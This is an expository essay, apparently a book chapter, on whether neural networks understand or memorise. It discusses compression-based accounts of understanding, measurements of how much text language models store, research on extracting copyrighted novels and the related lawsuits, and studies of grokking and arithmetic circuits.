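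We also have reason not to expect simple laws inside an AI system. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding is compact partly because experts have to show other people that they can be trusted, and teachers have to pass on what they know in a limited time. Training a network for accurate prediction doesn't put these social pressures on it. The likely result is what they call opaque understanding, which allows good predictions but is too complicated for anyone to state. So the lack of a neat formula in a network is weak evidence that it has only memorised.

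### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn offers a definition that is meant to apply to machines as well as people. It concerns a system's understanding of one particular property of a target, such as the position of Venus in the solar system. The system has what he calls systematic understanding of that property insofar as it meets four conditions:

1. The system contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
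2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
3. There are suitable "bridge principles", stable rules that connect the terms of the model with those of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For the astronomer, the bridge principles include the rules that convert a calendar date into a time in the model, and a calculated position in space into a direction in the sky. Freeborn counts such rules as part of the system only if they are fixed beforehand and operate automatically. Otherwise an observer could invent a rule afterwards that made almost any machine look right. The requirement that the system itself derive the property has a similar purpose, so finding the position of Venus in a network with a probe is not enough to show that the network derives it.

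Freeborn treats memorisation as a limiting case, in which the length of the model grows with the number of examples and not with the complexity of the regularity behind them. The raw table fits this description because every night adds another 100 bits. The shorthand compresses the table to 15 bits a night, but those bits still give the position in full, so the shorthand is still a list of Venus's positions. The statement of the laws and orbits stays at 4,000 bits however long the table gets, and only the small corrections add up. This is why Freeborn regards compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

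He pairs this with a robustness test, in which the tester changes things that shouldn't affect the property, such as the lighting in a photograph or the units of a measurement, and checks whether the system's answers stay right. A system that relies on accidental details of its training examples will tend to fail. Freeborn accepts that what counts as irrelevant depends on one's interests. The wording of the table is irrelevant to someone studying Venus but matters to someone studying how Brahe wrote.

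In a small experiment, Freeborn fitted two systems to some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned curves that gave the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the recorded positions and captured real regularities, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. The other calculated the position from an elliptical orbit with adjustable numbers. It gave a year of 687.05 days, against a modern figure of about 687, and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096, against 0.093. But Freeborn had built in the ellipse and the law of equal areas, so the system only had to find the numbers, whereas Kepler had to find the shape. The curves are more interesting for the question of AI because they compress something about Mars, but only how it looks from the Earth, which puts them somewhere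 between shorthand and law.

### Compressing the wrong regularity

A system can also find a pattern that goes beyond the wording of its data but doesn't capture the subject. In shortcut learning, it uses a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no deeper connection to it. Freeborn mentions image classifiers that rely on a picture's texture or background.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In all but ten, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Listing the animals takes 1,000 bits. A system that looks only at the ground, and gives the matching animal a probability of 99%, can do it in about 81 bits plus the length of the rule, which is excellent compression. But for 1,000 new photographs of cows on a beach, the same system would need about 6,600 bits, compared with 1,000 for giving each animal a probability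 of 50%. The stenographer makes no predictions about where Venus will be, whereas the shortcut leads to confident mistakes.

Freeborn says that such a system compresses noise rather than signal. The link between cows and grass is a real regularity, so "noise" isn't quite the right word, but the link reflects where people photograph cows rather than what makes an animal a cow. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection won't expose the problem, because those cows are on grass too.

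Shortcuts complicate the distinction between understanding and lossy memorisation. The system in this example hasn't memorised any photographs and succeeds on many it has never seen, so it does generalise, but from the wrong feature. Freeborn thinks this is common because training rewards any feature that helps with prediction, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to learn others. This is one reason he expects networks' understanding to be real but fractured.

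### Zip files, the Sheffer stroke and tacit skill

A program that zips an astronomy book doesn't understand astronomy, so ordinary file compression looks like a counterexample to any close link between compression and understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit some structure, because it finds repeated strings and common symbols. This structure is in the text rather than the sky, but it is what allowed Delétang and colleagues to generate data with gzip, though the data was noisy.

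This answers the objection, but it seems to imply that the zip program has a very slight understanding of spelling. People who think understanding comes in degrees may not mind. Wilkenfeld avoids the result by limiting his definition to persons. He says a pattern in strings of symbols is a good way for a computer to store a proof, but people could hardly ever use it, so it seldom counts. That can't settle anything about AI, because it leaves open whether such patterns count for a system that can use them.

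The Sheffer stroke raises a different problem, a theory that is shorter but harder to understand. Logic normally uses several connecting words, including "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single one will do. It is written ↑, and A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. "A or B" then becomes:

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

Jean Nicod later reduced the axioms to a single formula as well. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that such systems are more unified than the usual ones but give people less understanding, which counts against judging a theory by its length alone.

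Queloz and Beckmann reply that the stroke shortens only L(M). There are fewer basic terms to state, but nearly every sentence gets longer. This increases L(D|M), and for everyday reasoning the total is longer. For someone who studies logic itself, the discovery that one connective is enough is an insight. Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only memorise a Sheffer-stroke system by brute force, and so haven't compressed it. He knew a student who memorised a long proof about such a system for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. Queloz and Beckmann's reply is more useful for AI because it doesn't depend on what people find hard, but it requires specifying first whether the data are sentences of everyday reasoning or facts about logic.

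Tacit skill poses the opposite difficulty, because it looks like understanding without compression. A chess grandmaster or a wise judge often can't state the principles behind a good decision. Queloz and Beckmann answer that someone can have a model without being able to put it into words. Nobody can store every chess position, so a grandmaster who copes with new ones must have retained something more general. Freeborn says much the same about a physicist who catches a ball without solving equations, and adds that the skill would probably fail on the Moon.

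We can reasonably infer compression from success on new cases, but not which model the system uses. A fielder might have a rough model of how balls fly, or might just run so that the ball keeps rising steadily in view, which is a rule about the fielder's own field of vision. Both would work for balls the fielder has never seen and are far shorter than a list of past catches.

### The records or the planets

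Each of these cases becomes easier once we ask what is being compressed. Queloz and Beckmann recommend asking the same question about language models. Everyone can agree that a model has compressed its training text, but it matters whether the model did so by capturing relations among the things the text describes or only relations among the words.

The answer may differ between subjects within the same model, and structure in the words isn't always shallow. A table of which words tend to follow which captures very little about English. A system that has captured English grammar has found much deeper structure, even though it can't use grammar to work out where Venus is. If the question is whether the system understands English, the text is the right place for it to have found structure.

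One can separate the two kinds of structure by changing the records and the planets independently. If Brahe's assistants word their entries differently, the stenographer has to write a new note, but the laws still give the right positions. If the assistants turn from Venus to Mars, the shorthand needs hardly any change, but it still can't be used to predict where Mars will be. The astronomer can keep the laws and needs only the numbers for the new orbit. Researchers can do the same with a language model by rewording a problem or by changing a fact in it, as with the transparent cupboard doors in the Maxi story.

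## How much text a model stores: random strings and a whole novel

Brahe's table contained two regularities, one in the wording and one in the planets. A table of random numbers contains neither, so a network that learns to predict its entries better than chance must have stored something about those particular entries. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *How much do language models memorize?* to measure how much a language model can store.

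They trained small networks on sequences of 64 tokens and drew each token at random from a set of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, it takes 11 bits to record each token and 704 bits to record each sequence. No amount of cleverness can lower that figure for a new sequence. If the trained network's surprisal on its training sequences is lower, the saving is what it has memorised:

bits memorised = bits in the random data − total surprisal under the trained network

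One of the networks had 6.9 million parameters. The more sequences it trained on, the more bits it memorised, until the total levelled off at about 25 million, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences. After that, as the training set grew, the network memorised fewer bits about each sequence.

Dividing 25 million bits by 6.9 million parameters gives a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Most of the other networks had capacities between 3 and 4, and Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 for this family of models. Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83, so networks use few of the extra bits to store data.

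### Memory relative to another model

Storage is harder to measure with ordinary text because a model can predict some of it without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A model that gives those digits a high probability may have memorised them or be able to multiply.

They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. What they call the unintended memorisation of a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves over the reference model:

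unintended memorisation = log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x)

If the reference model needs 40 bits to encode a stranger's phone number and the trained model needs 5, the trained model has memorised 35 bits. If both models can work out 2¹⁰⁰, both need almost no bits for it, and the formula gives zero. For random strings, the reference is the known probability of 1/2,048 for each token.

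The measured amount of memorisation depends heavily on the choice of reference model. For web text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a much larger collection that included the texts being tested, so anything those models had also memorised isn't counted. A famous poem and the capital of France would both count as general knowledge, although a model can't work out either of them. A weak reference model causes the opposite error. If it can't multiply, a trained model that calculates 2¹⁰⁰ will appear to have memorised the result.

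On web text, unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set until the network was full, and then fell. Predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the network's capacity and improved quickly once the training set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network with no room left to store separate texts has to rely on patterns that many texts share. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, also relate capacity to the size at which small networks begin to show grokking, a delayed switch from memorising to generalising.

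### Twenty-nine billion bits for fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the figure of 3.6 bits holds for a model of that size:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Suppose a good model needs about three bits per token to encode ordinary prose. The training text would then take 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times what the model can hold. So the model can't contain a full copy of its training data, even a very well compressed one.

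The average doesn't rule out exact copies of some texts, because a model needn't divide its capacity equally among texts. At 300,000 bits for a novel of 100,000 tokens, a model could hold about 96,000 novels in its 29 billion bits if it stored nothing else. A real model needs much of that capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned, but a few hundred novels would take up less than one per cent of the total.

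The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from unusual conditions. The networks in the random-string experiments were hundreds of times smaller than this model, and they processed about two billion sequences during training. A network trained on a set of 36,000 sequences therefore saw each one more than 50,000 times, whereas a large model may see an ordinary web page once or a few times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, caution that people easily mistake 3.6 for a general fact about language models, as some press coverage did.

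Morris and colleagues also note that their method gives a lower bound, since training may not make the best use of the parameters. But the conclusion about full copies doesn't depend on the exact number, because even if a model used all 16 bits of every parameter to store text, it would have less than 0.01 bits per token.

### A novel from its opening words

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for exact copies in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They picked half at random and half by hand. The hand-picked books included famous novels, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

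For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce a 50-token continuation only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is about ten bits of surprisal for 50 tokens, or a fifth of a bit per token.

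To check for lucky guesses, they ran the same test on books that came out after the Llama models had finished training. In one 2025 novel, every continuation except the copyright notice and popular quotations fell short of the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion. They also tested Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model reproduced only well-known quotations in the book, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

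Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of two books lay within continuations that had at least a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

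| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

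Large models generally memorised more than small ones, but models of similar size could differ widely. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for the slightly larger Qwen 2.5 72B. The length of the prompt also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

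In this test the researchers keep supplying genuine text, so it doesn't show that a model could write out a book unaided. Cooper and colleagues tested that with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the book's first line, and had it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and finally picks the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program added the next chapter heading to make it continue.

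The result was a nearly exact copy of a 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" where the reference copy had "Mum". A model that had retained only the style and plot could not have produced this copy.

The 0.1% threshold also misses a lot of memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* instead sets a threshold for each book, using the probability of the most probable passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the other memorised passages were too improbable for anyone to get by repeated sampling, but they were still far more probable than comparable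 prose the model had never seen.

This kind of comparison matters even more for short passages. When the same researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, it correctly continued 7.54% of training passages for ten tokens, compared with 1.84% of passages from articles that appeared after its training. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

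In experiments with large training sets, Morris and colleagues found that models reproduced training texts no more often than unseen ones, and concluded that generalisation explained all of the matches. That may be true of short sequences in a collection without duplicates, but generalisation can't explain all of the matches with *Harry Potter*.

### What a model is likely to store

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that appear all over the web. Models probably memorise more of popular books for the same reason, because people quote them and post extracts. But repetition doesn't fully explain the results either, since models of similar size differ widely in how much they memorised, even from books that their developers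 almost certainly all used.

A text's simplicity is another possible factor. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, prompted models with 100 tokens of a training text and compared the next 50 tokens the models produced with the original. Their score is the number of single-token changes needed to turn one into the other, so 0 is an exact copy and 50 means almost nothing matches. For individual texts, this score correlated only modestly (about 0.6) with how varied the original tokens were.

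They got a much clearer pattern by grouping the texts. They pooled the original continuations of all the texts with the same score d, and calculated the entropy of the pool:

H(d) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is token t's share of the pool, and the sum runs over all distinct tokens. Entropy is low when a few tokens make up most of the pool. For OLMo 2 7B, entropy rose in nearly a straight line from about 4 bits for exact copies to about 11 for complete failures, with a correlation of 0.945. The exact copies used only about a thousand different tokens. Huang and colleagues found similar lines for several other models and call the relation Entropy–Memorization Linearity.

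*Beyond the Black Box* interprets an earlier version of this law as showing that models memorise simpler text more easily. But Huang and colleagues got an equally good line (0.965) from test questions released after the model's training, which it can't have memorised. So the law may largely reflect how easy a text is to predict. The line for the new questions did start lower, and this difference helped them guess whether a model had trained on a given collection, correctly in eight cases out of ten. They acknowledge that the law can't predict the result for any single text.

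Morris and colleagues found that the most memorised texts are those with the rarest words, which looks like the opposite result. They trained a network on mostly English text, and nearly all of the 20 sequences it memorised most contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. It could recite one Japanese sequence after seeing a single token. The two results are compatible because the first measures how easily a model reproduces a text, and the second measures how much of the text it stores. General patterns let a model reproduce a predictable text while storing little of it, but they don't help with an unusual text, so a model that can reproduce one must have stored most of it.

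The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a good learner has to memorise rare cases. In a set of 10,000 bird photographs where 2,000 rare species each account for one photograph in 10,000 on average, about 740 of those species will appear exactly once by chance. They will also make up about 7% of new photographs. A learner that ignored single examples in case they were mistakes would get nearly all of these new photographs wrong, so it does better to memorise each example. But it can't tell a rare species from a mislabelled common one, so it also memorises some mistakes.

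Feldman's argument explains why memorisation can improve performance on new cases, which is a reason to expect stored examples even in a system that has learned every available rule. But it concerns the labels of rare examples, so it doesn't explain why a model would store 300 pages of a bestseller word for word. Repetition during training is a more likely reason, since each further copy of a passage trains the network again to predict its exact wording.

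### Copies that don't match word for word

Tests for exact text show only the minimum a model has retained. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of *Sandman Slim*. The model wrote a different story, and by the usual test it had reproduced nothing. But its narrator was named James Stark and nicknamed Sandman Slim, as in the novel, and the prompt contained neither name. The model had retained something about the book, or perhaps about reviews of it, without being able to recite the text.

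Some of these traces can be detected with a membership test, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the model was trained on it. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, such a test scored 0.97, where random guessing scores 0.5, even though the models could not recite any of the texts. The score falls as the training set grows. Morris and colleagues predict that for today's large models the test will do no better than chance on an average text, which would mean that most texts leave very little trace of their own.

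If up to five token changes are allowed, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would probably produce within 100,000 attempts per passage rises from 12.3% to at least 18.7%. This looser test would still miss paraphrases. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared 100,000 outputs of OLMo 2 13B with examples from the later stages of its training. Measures of shared characters detected little useful memorised data in the outputs, but the researchers argue that such measures capture memorisation poorly.

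A measure based on meaning would find more memorisation but also produce more false positives. Huang and colleagues deliberately left meaning out because the lawsuits over training data are about wording. That makes sense for copyright, but it works poorly for telling understanding from lossy memorisation, because a student who reworded a friend's notes would be counted as having memorised nothing.

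Counting bits captures lossy memorisation only in part. Unintended memorisation includes imperfect memory of a text's wording, because any improvement in the probabilities counts. But a model that remembers only the plot of a novel saves very few bits on the novel's exact words. Knowing the hero's name might save ten bits the first time it appears and almost nothing after that, because by then the name is in the text. A better way to find out whether a model has retained the plot is to ask it questions about the plot and compare its answers with those of a similar model that wasn't trained on the book.

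### The legal dispute over "compression"

In the United States, more than a hundred lawsuits accuse AI developers of infringing copyright, and some of the arguments depend on whether training is compression. In a case against Anthropic, the authors' side compared training to lossy compression and inferred that the model just repeats its training data. The journalist Alex Reisner drew a similar conclusion from the work on extracting books, writing in *The Atlantic* that "Large language models don't 'learn'—they copy".

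In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law professor Matthew Sag replies that the word "compression" is technically accurate but misleading. To most people it suggests an MP3 or a JPEG, which applies the same rules to every file and gives back something that looks or sounds like the original. A language model keeps a few texts almost whole and most hardly at all, and nobody can predict exactly which texts it will keep. Sag says "abstraction" or "learning" would be equally valid names for the process. He concludes that one memorised book doesn't show that a model has memorised the others to a similar degree.

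Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits, and Cooper take a position in between. They agree that the everyday comparison misleads, but object that Sag dismisses the word without addressing the technical facts behind it. A model stores measurable amounts of information, and for some books it stores enough to reproduce the text. They adopt an amendment to Chiang's comparison that Cooper had proposed with the legal scholar James Grimmelmann: "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry".

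Courts have also reached different conclusions. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same month, an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs it had learned from. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can easily get the work out of it. That rule may work for copyright, but it would leave out memories that affect a model's answers but are never recited.

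The facts best support Lemley and Cooper's position. The results for *Harry Potter* refute the claim that models keep only general patterns, and those for *Sandman Slim* count against the idea that models keep everything in their training data. Reisner's contrast between learning and copying also fails, because one network can do both. For example, Farné and colleagues' learner stored random labels and still applied a rule to new points.

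### From a stored novel to other answers

A model with a capacity of 0.002 bits per training token can't predict most of its training text by exact recall, so it must rely largely on regularities that many texts share. These may be regularities in the wording or in the subject, and some may be shortcuts, so ruling out a complete copy doesn't establish understanding.

The average also does not rule out recall in particular cases. Storing 10,000 exam questions with worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each, at three bits per token, would take 30 million bits, about a thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Websites copy well-known questions most often, so a model is more likely to memorise them than most other text. It could therefore score highly on such questions mostly from memory, even if it has memorised almost nothing else.

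## A small network that stops recalling sums and computes them

Arithmetic on a small loop of numbers makes it much easier to tell recall from computation, because researchers can list every possible question and know which ones a network was trained on. They have used this arithmetic to follow a network as it changed from recalling answers to computing them.

The arithmetic is modular addition, which works like a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. So 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible ordered pairs of numbers to add.

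In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table like this and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a system that had memorised a list would. After much more training on the same sums, their accuracy on the unseen ones rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. In their earlier paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz say that one researcher discovered grokking by leaving a training run going while on holiday.

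The best-known explanation of what happens inside such a network comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 38 comes after 37. The network had more than 200,000 weights, more than enough to store the roughly 3,800 training answers. It got the training sums right early on, but its accuracy on the other 70% didn't approach 100% until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times.

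A list of training answers can't explain that accuracy. A network could get 50 + 100 right by having memorised 100 + 50, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a similar network. While still memorising, that network answered swapped versions of its training sums correctly and failed on sums that were new in either order. But in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, swapping would have helped with only about 30% of the unseen sums.

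### Adding by going round a circle

The trained network places the numbers on circles. In the simplest arrangement, the 113 numbers are evenly spaced in order, so 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle has the same effect.

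The network actually uses five circles, which differ in how far apart they place consecutive numbers. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 moves a number k/113 of a full turn, so the number a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 in radians. Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, the network does the following:

1. It converts a and b into the coordinates of their points on the circle, which are cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
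2. It combines these into the coordinates of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last expression equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The network adds the scores from the five circles and chooses the answer with the highest total. The table shows this calculation for three possible answers to 100 + 50, simplified so that every circle counts equally.

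| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

On the first circle alone, 53 scores almost as high as 37. Using several circles makes the right answer stand out, because no wrong answer scores high on all of them.

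To check that the network relies on these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the effect, a method called ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the summed angles to the output, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses this method to produce its answers and doesn't just contain a trace of it.

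### The method forms before the test scores improve

Nanda and colleagues then took two measurements at earlier stages of training. In one, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, to see how well the circular method worked alone. In the other, they removed those frequencies to see how well the network did on the training sums without the circular method. The removal should hardly affect a network that relied on memorised answers.

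During the first 1,400 passes through the training set, the network memorised the training sums, and it got better at them even with the five frequencies removed. From then until about pass 9,400, it developed the circular method. Removing the frequencies did more and more damage, and the output from the frequencies alone began to improve, but the full network still did badly on unseen sums. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost what remained of its memorised solution, and its results on unseen sums suddenly improved. Nanda and colleagues call these phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

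The cleanup depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls all the weights towards zero during training. The circular method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so once it works, weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar restraint, the networks never grokked. With enough training sums, results on seen and unseen sums improved together.

So someone who tested the network on new sums at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though most of a general method was already in place. Failure on new cases is good evidence about what a system can do at that moment, but weaker evidence about what mechanisms it contains.

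### The network becomes simpler

If a network replaces a list of memorised answers with a rule, it should become easier to describe. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tried to measure this change in networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113.

Ordinary compression of a network's weights reveals almost nothing, because most of the file is left over from the random values set at the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression. They rounded each network's weights and replaced its grids of weights with simpler approximations, then searched for the smallest file that kept the loss within a set distance of the original. Their files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from ordinary compression.

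By this measure, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without weight decay or another restraint stayed complex and never generalised. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) had already reported a similar fall, using a different measure, in networks that learned addition modulo 31.

The fall in complexity is a useful sign of generalisation, but it probably can't serve as a definition. The size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on a network's complexity, and a cruder version of DeMoss and colleagues' method, which used rounding alone, missed the fall in some networks that generalised. On another task in *Grokking as Compression*, complexity briefly rose again after the network had generalised. The restraints on the weights also make it hard to tell whether simplicity causes generalisation, since they push a network towards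 simplicity either way.

### Where the circles come from

He and colleagues explain how training alone produces the circular method. They studied an even simpler network with 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Training strengthens all of them, but at different speeds. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out strong and the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are well aligned for it. That frequency soon dominates the neuron, and they compare its lucky start to a winning lottery ticket. They prove that this process occurs in a simplified network with small starting weights.

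A single neuron's output doesn't reliably indicate the answer, because it mixes the right signal with other waves. Adding the outputs of many neurons with evenly spread starting angles cancels most of these other waves. In the idealised version, two false peaks remain, at double each of the numbers being added. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, they are at 87 and 100, and each is half as high as the peak at the correct answer, 37.

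In He and colleagues' account, the change from memorising to computing is also less clear-cut. The frequencies in their network already grow during memorisation and form a rough version of the circular method that works only for the practised sums. Weight decay then prunes this into a version that works for all sums. Nanda and colleagues instead describe two separate solutions, one of which replaces the other. Both accounts may be right, because the networks differ in design and He and colleagues used 75% of the sums for training. But if a distorted form of a rule can work as a memory, researchers won't always be able to separate the parts of a network that store answers from the parts that compute them.

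Other researchers have found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. This method is called the "pizza", and Nanda and colleagues' is called the "clock". In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out one more general procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

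McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Doubling the modulus therefore adds a few frequencies but makes the full table of sums four times as long. Freeborn regards growth in line with the number of examples as the mark of memorisation, so by his criterion this slower growth suggests that the network is not memorising.

### When memorising is slower than learning the rule

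In May 2026, Song and Ye tested whether a network memorises whenever it has room to, mainly using division modulo a prime number, where a ÷ b means the number that gives a when multiplied by b. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to get 99% of unseen divisions right, and how long the same networks took to memorise equally large tables of random answers.

They estimated that these networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, well below Morris and colleagues' 3.6 for a different family of models. The answers to half of the divisions modulo 113 contain about 43,000 bits, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. The smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters, so they had probably found something more compact than a list of answers.

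Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to memorise the data, yet they generalised with no delay. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning the rule. Small networks memorise slowly because the data fill most of their capacity, so they learn the rule first. As networks get larger, both processes speed up, but memorising speeds up more. Past a certain size, memorising is faster, so the network memorises first and groks later.

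Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began. But the predicted size was about 48% too high, and the researchers would have to recalibrate the prediction for each new training set-up. From the same measurements, they predicted that no size of network would reliably grok for primes above about 168. They found reliable grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. Their measure of how long a network takes to learn the rule also includes any memorising along the way.

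So even when a network has enough room for a full list of answers, nobody can infer that it has stored one.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The evidence about these small networks is unusually clear because the researchers could test every sum and already knew the rule. But Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work and their measurements apply only to small networks on this one task. Language models, by contrast, learn arithmetic alongside everything else, from text that was not arranged to teach it.

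In 2025 Anthropic published, on the research website Transformer Circuits Thread, two linked studies of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal steps. Each of its units, called a feature, responds to a recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features led to an answer.

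To add 36 and 59, the model uses at least two paths at once. One path deals only with the last digits. It contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to "ends in 5". Another path roughly estimates the sum by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

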